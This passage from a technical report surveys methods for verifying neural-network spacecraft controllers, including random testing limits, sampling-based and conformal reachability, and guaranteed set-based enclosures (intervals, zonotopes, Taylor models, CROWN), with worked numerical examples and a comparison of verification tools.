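A single distribution can also combine two kinds of uncertainty. Winds change from flight to flight, whereas a vehicle's aerodynamic coefficients have fixed values that engineers know only approximately. Hanson and Beard recommend treating the two differently. If one satellite in 1,000 has moments of inertia for which the controller fails on every flight, a large enough campaign that draws a new satellite for each run would find a 0.1% failure rate. It would usually pass a 99.73% success requirement, even though that one satellite would always fail. For NASA's Ares I rocket, engineers defined several vehicle models, including a heavy, slow one and a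 light, fast one, and the procedure calls for a separate campaign on each.

If the simulator is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Hanson and Beard describe this as "just playing with incorrect statistics".

### Does the argument from adversarial examples apply?

The best-known argument against random testing of neural networks comes from image classifiers. A network that labels nearly every photograph correctly can mislabel one after a change to its pixels that is too small to see. Random noise of the same size rarely causes a mislabeling, so random tests rarely find these adversarial examples. A spacecraft controller that has passed all its random tests may have similar failures.

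Part of the effect comes from the number of inputs. Suppose a network's output is an equally weighted sum of n inputs, and each input can shift up or down by the same small amount. Shifts chosen to push the output the same way add up to n times the effect of a single shift, while random shifts mostly cancel and leave about √n times that effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the chosen shifts have about 390 times the effect of random ones. For a guidance network whose six inputs are a position and a velocity, the factor is only 2.4. Such a network can still have small bad regions if its output is steep or oscillates rapidly.

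The argument is much stronger for disturbances over a long flight. The asteroid-belt transfer from the first section has about 40,000 commands and a total velocity change of 14.6 km/s. If the thrust has an independent random error of 1% at each command, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.7 m/s. If the engine is always 1% too weak, the total is off by 146 m/s. (Both figures ignore the network's own corrections.) A badly calibrated engine produces the second case on every flight, but a campaign that draws a new error for every command will practically never include it. A campaign can cover both cases by drawing constant biases as well as random noise.

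Adversarial examples show that a controller that rarely fails can still fail in some states. This is consistent with the binomial bound, which limits the failure rate but doesn't rule out failures. Navigation errors also aren't chosen to make the spacecraft crash. If the mission can accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the existence of a few states where the controller fails doesn't make the test result wrong.

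### Searching for failures

An engineer can also search for failures directly. Let m(x₀) be the smallest distance to the unsafe region along the flight from x₀, counted as negative if the flight enters it. An optimiser can start from random states and repeatedly adjust each one to reduce m. If the dynamics and the network are smooth, it can use derivatives of the flight with respect to x₀ to choose the direction of each adjustment.

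Searching with an optimiser can help a great deal. Suppose the unsafe starting states again fill 1/100,000 of the region, but the optimiser reaches them from anywhere in a surrounding 1% of it. Then 299 searches from random starting states have a 95% chance of finding a failure, while plain random sampling needs about 300,000 runs for the same chance. Each search takes many simulations, but usually far fewer than the thousand or so that would cancel the saving. If nothing around the unsafe states guides the optimiser towards them, the search is no better than random sampling.

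A search that finds a failure falsifies the controller, at least for the model in the simulator. If it finds none, the verdict remains *unknown*, and the search doesn't give a failure rate either, because the optimiser's states are not independent draws from the mission's distribution. A sensible campaign would therefore run the search first to find problems and then a fresh random sample to estimate the rate. According to the ESA cost study, worst-case analysis should bring a similar benefit by revealing critical scenarios early and saving rounds of tuning. Samples can also guide a sound verification tool. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide where to split a region before bounding each piece.

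### Estimating a whole reachable set from samples

An estimate of the reachable set could be checked against many requirements at once, whereas counting failures tests only one at a time. The obvious estimate is the convex hull of the sampled end states (the shape a rubber band would form around them), but this is generally too small because the samples almost never include the most extreme states.

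Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, fix this by padding the hull by a distance ε in every direction. Let f be the function from starting states to end states. They assume that:

- f is Lipschitz with a known constant L, so two starting states a distance d apart end at most Ld apart;
- the sampling has probability at least Λ of landing within ε/(2L) of any given point on the boundary of the starting region;
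- the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting region.

The boundary of the starting region can be covered by D balls of radius ε/(2L). The chance that M samples all miss a particular ball is at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so the chance that at least one ball contains no sample is at most D(1 − Λ)ᴹ. If every ball contains a sample, every boundary state lies within ε/L of a sample, and its end state lies within ε of that sample's end state. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set.

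This is a much stronger result than a failure rate. Unless the sample is unlucky, the set covers every starting state, including the worst. The analyst controls the chance of an unlucky sample, and no other probability is involved, so the result needs no assumption about how often each state occurs in flight.

Lew and colleagues tried the method on a system with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. With L = 1 and ε = 0.02, 1,400 samples on the boundary ensure that the padded hull encloses the reachable set with probability at least 99.99%. The method was faster and tighter than ReachLP, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds, which grew looser with each step. They also used the method inside a model predictive controller for a robot that floats on a flat table and moves with cold-gas thrusters, a common stand-in for a spacecraft. The robot's mass could be anywhere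 from 10 to 18 kg. With 1,000 samples per set, their controller steered the robot to the goal, while under a version that ignored the uncertainty, the robot hit an obstacle.

The assumptions become harder to satisfy for a spacecraft. For a square starting region with sides of 0.5, the formula gives roughly the 1,400 samples above. For a six-dimensional cube with the same side length, L and ε, it gives on the order of 100 billion. The analyst also needs a valid L for the whole closed loop. Multiplying together the bounds for each step gives a valid L, but it is often too large to be useful. For the toy vehicle in the first section, this method gives L = 117 after 50 steps, while the true value is about 0.005. An L estimated from the samples themselves would be tighter, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate.

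Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that the growth with dimension is unavoidable in general. Let n be the number of state variables, T the time horizon, and K the Lipschitz constant of the equation of motion. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting region, and r the accuracy wanted, meaning that neither the estimate nor the true set may extend more than r beyond the other. For small enough r, any method that works from fewer than

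(e^(KT) R/r)ⁿ ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

independent random end states will, for some system in the class they study, miss that accuracy with probability greater than δ. With KT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 210 samples for two variables and 7 million for six. A system that pulls nearby flights together may need far fewer, since the result concerns the hardest system with a given K.

Directed sampling, in which an algorithm chooses samples to spread the end states out, also helps, but reducing the error still gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with four, six and eight state variables and measured how quickly the error fell as they added samples. Based on their fitted curves, halving the error with four variables takes about 12 times as many samples with random sampling and 7 times as many with directed sampling. With eight variables,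 the factors are about 65 for random sampling and 23 for directed sampling. Liu and colleagues conclude that directed sampling improves the constants and not the scaling, but their curves are steeper with it, so it did improve the rate in these tests.

### Scenario optimisation

A cheaper approach gives up on covering every state. In scenario optimisation, the analyst picks a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and computes the smallest one that contains all N sampled end states. Theory then gives a guarantee on two levels: with confidence 1 − δ, the shape contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the probability. (Here ε is a probability, not a distance.) Mejia, Devonport and Arcak (2021), in *DaDRA*, a software library for such estimates, give the sample size for ellipsoids and similar shapes in n dimensions as

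N = (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + (n² + 3n)/2), rounded up.

The required number of samples depends on the dimension because a shape with more adjustable parameters can fit a particular sample more closely. With ε = 5% and δ one in a billion, the formula gives 1,510 samples for six variables and 3,504 for twelve. This growth is quadratic rather than exponential, so the number of runs remains manageable. A simple count of failures would need only 405 runs without a failure for the same ε and δ. The additional runs are needed to produce a set that the analyst can check against requirements written later.

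Mejia and colleagues used the DaDRA library to estimate the altitude range of a quadrotor with 12 state variables that must climb one metre. They plotted the result beside the range from JuliaReach, a set-based tool, and took the similarity as evidence that sampling is as effective as set-based methods on simple systems. But JuliaReach's set covers every flight in the model, while DaDRA's can leave out a fraction ε of them, possibly including the unsafe ones.

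The same theory can handle unknown noise. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, divide the state space into regions and use noise samples to bound the probability of moving between regions. They compute a controller that does well for every probability within those bounds. Their method covers linear dynamics, and it designs a new controller rather than testing an existing network.

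### Conformal prediction and learned controllers

Much of the 2025–2026 work on statistical guarantees for learned controllers uses conformal prediction. An engineer might simulate 999 flights and score each one, for example by its largest distance from a predicted path. If the next flight comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest simulated score. A tube of that radius around the predicted path therefore contains the entire next flight with probability at least 99%. The argument does not depend on the form of the network or the distribution of the flights.

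The 99% is an average over possible sets of 999 calibration flights. About 7% of such sets would give a tube that contains less than 98.5% of future flights. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) accounts for this variation with a two-level guarantee like that of scenario optimisation. With a stated confidence over the random draw of calibration flights, a new trajectory has at least a stated probability of staying inside the computed sets at every time step.

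The new flight must be generated in the same way as the calibration flights, with the same controller. The same paper notes that its guarantee applies to the starting distribution and control policy that produced the data, so the probability may change when someone uses the sets to check another controller. Retraining a network after calibration has the same effect. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) handles this correctly by using conformal prediction to decide when to switch from the normal controller to a learned safe one, then calibrating again on flights flown by the combined controller.

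*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to closed-loop runs with random starting states and disturbances, and calls the result "formal verification". The controller is not verified as this report uses the term, because a small fraction of flights may still fail and the result does not identify which ones.

Guarantees of this kind also weaken when an analysis combines several. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) requires two conformal bounds to both hold, so it adds their failure probabilities. Over a long flight, these probabilities can add up until no guarantee is left. Even 100 bounds that each have a 0.1% chance of failing may guarantee only 90% for the whole flight.

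In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use samples only for the unknown part of the system's dynamics. Conformal prediction gives an interval for this part at each time step, and reachability analysis checks that the system stays safe for every value inside those intervals. They also train the controller to extend the time over which this guarantee holds.

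## Enclosing the closed loop step by step with guaranteed bounds

Most set-based tools follow much the same cycle, computing a new enclosure of the states at each command. They differ mainly in how they represent the sets, which largely determines whether the bounds stay close to the actual trajectories or grow too loose to be useful.

### The cycle for one command

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle for a sample-and-hold controller. Let X be the set of possible states when the network receives a new measurement.

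1. Compute a set U that contains the network's command for every state in X.
2. Enclose the motion from X under the commands in U until the next command is due. Tools usually cut this period into shorter time segments and compute one enclosure for each.
3. Check every segment against the requirement.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new X and start again, until the time horizon.

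If X contains every real state at one command, the new X contains every real state at the next. The starting region contains all the starting states by definition, so X contains every real state at every command until the end.

In step 2, the command is constant but its value is uncertain. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) treats the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. A single set can then represent each state together with its command.

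Anything else between the sensors and the thrusters needs an enclosure too. In Wang and colleagues' version of the docking problem, the network's inputs include scaled positions, the chaser's speed and a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target, and its output passes through a tanh before it becomes a force. At one command per second, the 40-second docking problem in the yearly competition takes 40 cycles. The asteroid-belt transfer would take about 40,000 cycles.

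### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest description of a set is an interval for each variable. The rules of interval arithmetic follow from taking the worst case at each end:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],  [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

An increasing function such as tanh maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the result.

Suppose a vehicle on a line is x metres from its target. Its controller commands a velocity of −tanh(x) metres per second and holds it for half a second, so the next position is

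x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x).

The tanh stands in for the network. If x starts anywhere in [0, 1], the next position lies in [0, 0.619], because x⁺ increases with x and tanh(1) is about 0.762. Interval arithmetic gives

[0, 1] − 0.5 × [0, 0.762] = [−0.381, 1].

This bound is correct, but more than twice as wide as the true range. As with the toy vehicle in the first section, it pairs each end of the range with the command meant for the other end. This is called the dependency problem. When a variable appears twice in a formula, interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated, so even x − x comes out as [−1, 1] instead of 0.

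After a second command, the true range is [0, 0.344], while the interval has grown to [−0.762, 1.182].

Splitting the starting interval tightens the bounds, because a position near 0 is no longer paired with the command for a position near 1. The halves [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] give [−0.231, 0.5] and [0.119, 0.769], which together cover [−0.231, 0.769]. More pieces tighten the bounds further, but the computation grows quickly with dimension. Raising the lower end to about −0.03 takes 15 pieces, and 15 pieces along each of six state variables would make more than 11 million boxes.

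### Keeping the link between state and command

A better approach is to bound the command by functions of the state. On [0, 1], the graph of tanh curves downward, so it lies above the chord between its end points and below any tangent. With the tangent at 0.5, this gives

0.762x ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.786x + 0.069.

Substituting these lines into the formula for the next position gives

0.607x − 0.034 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.619x.

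For x in [0, 1], the next position therefore lies in [−0.034, 0.619]. Even without any splitting, the upper end is exact and the lower end is off by only 3.4 centimetres.

The plain interval calculation used the exact range of tanh, [0, 0.762], so a better analysis of the controller alone could not have improved the result. The two lines bound that range less accurately, since the upper one reaches 0.855 at x = 1, but they give a much tighter result because they preserve the fact that a larger x comes with a stronger command towards zero. The interval calculation loses this link, which caused most of its looseness.

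### The wrapping effect

With more than one variable, boxes cause a second problem. When a chaser coasts near its target, its motion out of the orbital plane follows z̈ = −n²z. If we plot z against ż/n, the state moves around a circle once per orbit, and a square of starting states rotates without changing size. A tool that uses boxes must draw an upright box around the tilted square at each step, then rotate that larger box in the next step.

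If the tool takes eight steps per orbit, each one turns the square by 45° and widens the box by a factor of √2. After one orbit, every real state is back where it started, and the box is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps widen the box more, and as they shrink, the growth over one orbit approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

This is the wrapping effect. The box can't represent a tilted shape exactly, so it includes extra states at the corners, and the next step's calculation carries them forward as if they were reachable. Unlike the dependency problem, the wrapping effect occurs even when the formula for each step uses every variable only once.

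### Zonotopes

Zonotopes can tilt. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ,

where c is the centre, each gᵢ is a fixed vector called a generator, and each multiplier aᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. To rotate a zonotope, or apply any other matrix to it, a tool multiplies the centre and the generators by the matrix. The result is exact, so the coasting chaser's set is the right size after one orbit.

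Shared multipliers also preserve the link between state and command. In the half-second example, write the starting position as 0.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. On [0, 1], tanh(x) exceeds the chord 0.762x by at most 0.082. The commanded velocity is therefore

−0.422 − 0.381a − 0.041b,

where b is a new multiplier for the approximation error. Adding half of this to the position gives

0.289 + 0.310a − 0.020b.

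The terms in a partly cancel because they refer to the same starting position. The range is [−0.041, 0.619], slightly looser than before because the upper and lower bounds on tanh now have the same slope.

Each approximated neuron can add a multiplier like b. The docking network has 512 hidden neurons, so 40 commands could add about 20,000 multipliers. Tools periodically merge small generators into a box to keep the computation manageable. Merging brings back some wrapping and discards the links those generators carried.

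### Polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes have straight edges and are symmetric about their centre, so they fit poorly around the curved sets that nonlinear motion produces. A cloud of spacecraft spread along an orbit, for example, curves with the orbit. A polynomial zonotope can follow such a curve because it also allows products and powers of the multipliers. It can exactly describe the points (a, a²), with a from −1 to 1, which form an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope containing this arc would also include points away from it.

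*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a definition of polynomial zonotopes with two kinds of generator. Dependent generators have products of shared multipliers as coefficients, which record how the variables vary together. Independent generators each have their own multiplier and hold the accumulated errors. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a polynomial equation of motion in discrete time adds no error. A sigmoid or tanh always adds error because no polynomial zonotope can match its graph exactly, so the tool has to replace the function with a polynomial and add a bound on the difference.

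### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p in the starting state and an interval I that bounds the error. Huang and colleagues emphasise that this encloses a function, not just a range. For any starting state x₀, p(x₀) + I is a small box that contains the state reached from x₀. A range alone shows only that some flight might end in a given place.

Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their intervals. Multiplying (p, I) by (q, J) gives the polynomial pq, from which the tool cuts the terms above a chosen degree. If r stands for those terms and B(·) for an interval that contains a polynomial's range, the new error interval is

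I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r).

The discarded terms therefore become part of the error bound.

In the example, let d = x − 0.5. A second-degree expansion of tanh around 0.5, with a bound on the third derivative, gives

tanh(x) = 0.462 + 0.786d − 0.363d² ± 0.042,

and so x⁺ = 0.269 + 0.607d + 0.182d² ± 0.021. For d between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position lies in [−0.010, 0.639]. The lower end is better than with the two lines and the upper end is worse.

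Taylor models also handle the motion between commands. When the command is held constant, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations give the state at the end of the period as an exact linear function of the state and command at the start. For nonlinear equations, tools such as Flow\* use Picard iteration, which starts from a rough polynomial for the trajectory, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the equation of motion, integrates, and repeats. The tool then adds a trial error interval to the polynomial and repeats the substitution and integration. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the true trajectory stays within the bounds.

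Take ẋ = −x from x = 1 over 0.1 seconds, with the polynomial 1 − t and a guessed error of [−0.01, 0.01]. Substituting and integrating gives

1 − t + t²/2 − (an integral of the error).

Over 0.1 seconds, t²/2 lies in [0, 0.005] and the integral in [−0.001, 0.001], so the new error lies in [−0.001, 0.006]. This interval fits inside the guess, which proves the bound. The true error at the end is 0.0048. If the interval had not fitted, the tool would have tried a larger guess or a shorter step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses the same check and repeats it to tighten the interval.

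### Taking a Taylor model through a network

To pass a Taylor model through a network, POLAR multiplies it by the first layer's weights, adds the offsets, and approximates each activation function with a polynomial over the range its input can take. It then repeats these steps for each later layer. The result is still a polynomial in the starting state. Earlier methods such as *ReachNN* (2019) fitted one polynomial to the whole network. This required sampling the network's input space and, according to Huang and colleagues, limited these methods to systems with only a few inputs.

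ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. Over [−1, 1], the second-degree Bernstein polynomial for ReLU is (x + 1)²/4. It never falls below ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25, at x = 0. Lowering the polynomial by 0.125 therefore keeps the error within 0.125 in either direction. The same method with a straight line gives an error of up to 0.25.

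Because the errors are still intervals, wrapping can loosen their bounds as each layer's weights mix them. POLAR postpones this by storing each error interval with the product of the matrices that later act on it, and computing a range only when necessary. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

The most accurate polynomial for one neuron doesn't always give the tightest bound on its output. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomials for a sigmoid, with errors of at most 0.00019 and 0.00024. When they feed the same Taylor model into both, the more accurate polynomial produces an error of about ±0.047 and the other about ±0.025. The more accurate one has a larger cubic term, which amplifies the uncertainty already in the input. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and chooses between them after combining each with the input.

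Xie and Alanwar found a more basic limit of Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function near one point. The Taylor series of tanh centred at zero converges only for |x| below π/2, about 1.57, because tanh becomes infinite at ±iπ/2 in the complex plane. On a wider interval, raising the degree makes the error larger. For a sigmoid on [−4, 4], whose output lies between 0 and 1, the tenth-degree Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 3.46. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval, is wrong by at most 0.00044.

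The gain in a closed loop is much smaller, because other sources of error dominate. At degree four, Chebyshev polynomials let Xie and Alanwar handle starting sets 5% to 67% wider for systems with neural network controllers, and 2% wider for an orbit under gravity. In two other systems, switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned an *unknown* verdict into a proof. These proofs apply to a discretised version of the motion, so a proof for the continuous flight would also need a bound on the discretisation error. Networks with sine activations should benefit less, since the sine has no such singularities. For these networks, Xie and Alanwar put the advantage at no more than a factor of two in the width one polynomial can cover.

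### Bounding a whole network with straight lines

High-degree polynomials take a lot of computation for large networks. CROWN, a method developed to check image classifiers, uses only straight lines. It places each neuron's activation function between an upper and a lower line that hold over the range of that neuron's input. It works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each neuron in that sum with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

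The result is two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above. Working backward lets the effects of different neurons cancel before the tool computes a range. More error would accumulate if the tool worked forward and chose lines for each layer without regard to later layers.

Some neurons allow a choice of lines. Take the toy vehicle from the first section, with x⁺ = x + 0.1u and u = −x. Two ReLU neurons can compute this command exactly:

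u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

For x in [−1, 1], the best upper line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + 0.5, but ax is a valid lower line for any slope a from 0 to 1. With the mirror image of these lines for the other neuron, CROWN gives

−(0.5 + a)x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −(0.5 + a)x + 0.5.

| Slope a | Bound on the command | Bound on the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.95, 0.95] |
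| 1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.9, 0.9] |
| True range | [−1, 1] | [−0.9, 0.9] |

With a = 0, the bound on the command is exact, but the bound on the next position shows no progress towards zero. With a = 1, the bound on the command is twice as wide as necessary, but the bound on the next position is exact. A verifier tuned for the tightest command range would therefore choose a = 0, the worst slope for the closed loop.

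It therefore makes sense to choose the lines according to the next state. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the network and a discrete-time equation of motion as one function and bounds its output directly. This preserves the link between state and command within a step. But the result is an interval for each state variable, so if the next step starts from that box, wrapping can still occur between steps.

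Shen and Chou carry the links across steps as well. They require CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, as in the zonotope example, so that the network's output is a linear function of the state plus an interval. This is a first-degree Taylor model, which their program DiffReach can pass straight to the equations of motion. DiffReach keeps every Taylor model linear or nearly linear, which suits graphics processors and makes the computation differentiable, so training can penalise a controller for large enclosures. The drawback is that most of the curvature goes into the error interval.

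### How the tools combine these parts

CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax took part in the 2026 competition. POLAR-Express did not, but its design is useful for comparison. The table draws on the tool descriptions by Sasaki and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

| Tool | Network | Motion | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes, layer by layer | polynomial zonotopes | one type of set throughout |
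| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | converts between the two |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN's linear bounds | Taylor models, using Flow\* | combines the bounds with the Taylor models symbolically |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models | polynomials in the starting state throughout |
| immrax | CROWN's linear bounds | moving intervals or polytopes | continuous feedback, with no held command |

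The best experimental evidence for keeping the link between command and state comes from a baseline that Wang and colleagues built. They used α,β-CROWN, a strong network verifier, to compute an interval for each command, and passed the interval to Flow\*. This combination proved none of their test properties, while POLAR-Express, which uses Taylor models throughout, proved most of them and disproved the rest. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express, so they had an interest in the result, but the baseline's failure is what we would expect from the half-second example, since a tight range for the command doesn't help much once its link to the state is lost.

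POLAR's Taylor models pass through the network as polynomials in the starting state, and CROWN-Reach's developers say they combine its linear bounds with Taylor models symbolically. Shen and Chou say that both tools also typically connect the network and the motion through intervals, which describes the baseline but doesn't match the tools' own documentation.

CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds, which take little compute and run on graphics processors, so it can handle large networks and split the starting region into many pieces that it analyses in parallel. POLAR-Express uses more compute on each piece to capture curvature, which should reduce the need for splitting.

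JuliaReach lets the user set the degree of its Taylor models separately for time and for the starting state. In the 2026 competition, its developers used third- or fifth-degree expansions in time but only first-degree expansions in the starting state. A first-degree Taylor model at a fixed time is essentially a zonotope, so converting it to a zonotope for the network should lose little. But the error interval has to cover any curvature of the set, and the developers split the starting region for several problems.

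CORA avoids the conversion, can represent bent sets, and can refine its approximations of individual neurons when the first result is too loose. Before starting a proof, it simulates random flights. If one breaks the requirement, CORA encloses that single flight with guaranteed bounds so that a numerical error in the simulator can't produce a false counterexample.

Other methods are designed to avoid a long chain of forward steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a given set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also works in both directions, using hybrid zonotopes. Some of the multipliers in a hybrid zonotope can only be −1 or 1, so it can exactly represent a set made of separate pieces or the two straight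 parts of a ReLU. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu skip the intermediate sets. They treat the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state and search for its smallest and largest values. The search uses a Lipschitz constant estimated from the points already evaluated, so the guarantee depends on that estimate.

immrax takes a different approach to the motion itself. In its interval mode, it turns a system with n variables into one with 2n, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes this kind of method. To find how fast the lower bound on one variable can fall, the tool considers only states in which that variable is at its lower bound, since a flight has to pass through such a state to leave the box. This removes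 much of the dependency problem, and one simulation of the larger system bounds every flight. The set is still a box, however, so it can wrap. A newer mode uses polytopes, sets with flat faces that can tilt, which move with a central trajectory.

immrax currently models the network as updating its command continuously. In the half-second example, a vehicle starting at 1 metre would reach 0.663 metres with continuous feedback, but it reaches 0.619 with the held command. With a two-second hold, the vehicle overshoots the target by about half a metre, which never happens with continuous feedback. A correct enclosure for continuous feedback can therefore miss states that the real vehicle reaches. In the competition's single pendulum problem, the controller meets the requirement with held commands but fails it with continuous feedback. For flight software that holds its commands, a proof from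 immrax would need an additional bound on the effect of the hold.

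## Mapping starting states to mission events with Taylor polynomials

The tools in the previous section compute a new enclosure at every command, so their bounds can loosen many times during a long flight. Evans and Armellin first derive a polynomial that maps the starting state directly to the state at a mission event, such as the closest approach to a target. They then bound that polynomial once, over the region of starting states.

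The steps are easiest to follow on an example small enough to work by hand. A craft approaches a gate at 1 m/s and brakes at a constant 0.004 m/s². It starts 100 + δ metres from the gate, where δ is a position error of up to 10 metres either way, and it must pass through the gate at no more than 0.54 m/s. Braking at a rate a over a distance s lowers the squared speed by 2as, so the speed at the gate is

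v = √(1 − 2 × 0.004 × (100 + δ)) = √(0.2 − 0.008δ).

A craft that starts 90 metres away has the least room to brake and arrives at 0.5292 m/s. One that starts 110 metres away arrives at 0.3464 m/s. Every flight therefore meets the limit, the fastest by about 1 cm/s. The method has to show this without the formula, because there is no such formula for a flight steered by a neural network.

### Polynomials in place of numbers

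An ordinary simulation stores each state variable as a number, while differential algebra stores it as a polynomial in the deviations from a reference flight and drops every term above a chosen order. In the example, the starting distance is 100 + δ instead of 100. *Time-Optimal Collision Avoidance Via a Greedy Polynomial Backward Sweep* (2026) describes differential algebra as a form of automatic differentiation, since the polynomial's coefficients are the variable's derivatives, up to constant factors.

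Sums and products of polynomials follow the rules of school algebra. For other functions, the program uses their Taylor series. Suppose the input to a sine neuron is 0.5 + 0.2x, where x is some deviation in the starting state. To second order, the output is

sin(0.5) + 0.2 cos(0.5) x − 0.02 sin(0.5) x² = 0.479 + 0.176x − 0.010x².

An ordinary simulation would compute only the 0.479. The other two terms describe how the neuron's output changes when the flight starts from a different state.

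Martin Berz developed the technique in the 1980s to describe beams in particle accelerators. It works with almost any simulator, because numerical integration is a series of additions, multiplications and function evaluations, all of which a program can do with polynomials. Evans and Armellin put the network into the equations of motion, giving ẋ = f(x, N(x)), and integrate with a high-order Runge–Kutta scheme. The polynomial state passes through every layer of the network at each stage of each step. The result, which Evans and Armellin call the transfer map, gives every component of the final state as a polynomial in the starting deviations.

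Unlike a Taylor model, the transfer map has no interval to bound the discarded terms. This makes the calculation faster and prevents error intervals from building up along the flight, but the analyst has to estimate the error afterwards.

Each polynomial of order k in n deviations has (n + k)!/(n! k!) coefficients. At order 4, that is 15 for two deviations and 210 for six. A longer flight takes more integration steps but does not change the number of coefficients.

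In the braking example, the constant braking command stands in for the network. After t seconds, the remaining distance d and the speed v are

d = 100 + δ − t + 0.002t²,  v = 1 − 0.004t.

The speed at a given time does not depend on δ. The gate speeds differ only because a craft that starts farther away brakes for longer before it arrives. A transfer map for a fixed time therefore does not help check a speed limit at the gate.

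### Finding the event on the reference flight

The program simulates the reference flight (δ = 0) and evaluates the event condition at every integration step. For a closest approach, it stores the smallest value so far and its time. For entry into a planet's sphere of influence, it stops at the first step inside. In both cases, the stored time is usually slightly off because the event falls between two steps.

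Suppose the steps are 10 seconds apart. The first one past the gate is at 140 seconds, when the craft is 0.8 metres beyond it and moving at 0.44 m/s. Let τ be a small change in the time. Then

d = −0.8 − 0.44τ + 0.002τ².

The program inverts this polynomial to express τ as a polynomial in d, then sets d to zero. The correction is −1.8182 seconds to first order, −1.8032 seconds to second order and −1.8034 seconds to third order. The craft therefore reaches the gate at 138.1966 seconds, when its speed is √0.2, or about 0.4472 m/s.

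### Removing time from the map

The next step is to describe neighbouring flights near that moment. At 138.1966 seconds, a craft that started δ metres farther away still has δ metres to go, and its speed is 0.4472 m/s. To extend this description a little before and after that time, Evans and Armellin use Picard iteration, the repeated substitution and integration from the previous section. The first pass gives

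v = 0.4472 − 0.004τ,  d = δ − 0.4472τ,

and the second adds the missing term to the distance:

d = δ − 0.4472τ + 0.002τ².

Further passes change nothing in this example. In general, each pass makes one more order in τ exact, so an order-4 expansion takes four passes.

The speed is now a function of τ, but the requirement concerns the gate, where d = 0, whatever the time. The program therefore has to find the τ at which each flight reaches the gate. Evans and Armellin pair the equation for d with the trivial equation δ = δ, so that there are as many equations as unknowns, and invert the pair. In this case, the inversion amounts to moving the linear term to the left,

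τ = (δ + 0.002τ²)/0.4472,

and substituting the right-hand side into itself. Ignoring τ² gives 2.236δ. Each substitution then makes one more order correct, and after three of them

τ = 2.236δ + 0.02236δ² + 0.000447δ³ + 0.0000112δ⁴.

So a craft that starts 1 metre farther away arrives about 2.26 seconds later. Putting this polynomial into v = 0.4472 − 0.004τ removes time altogether. With s = δ/10, so that s runs from −1 to 1, the speed at the gate is

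v ≈ 0.44721 − 0.08944s − 0.00894s² − 0.00179s³ − 0.00045s⁴.

This is the event map. It is exactly the fourth-order Taylor polynomial of √(0.2 − 0.008δ), although the program never used that formula.

heyoka is an open-source program for integrating equations of motion, and its tutorial *Map inversion and event sensitivities* applies the same algorithm to an object that falls onto a sphere. A small random change to the starting state delays the impact by 0.15704 time units in a full simulation. A linear map predicts 0.1534, while the order-4 map agrees with the simulation to about one part in a million. *Probability of collision in nonlinear dynamics by moment propagation* (2025) uses such a map for the closest approach between two spacecraft.

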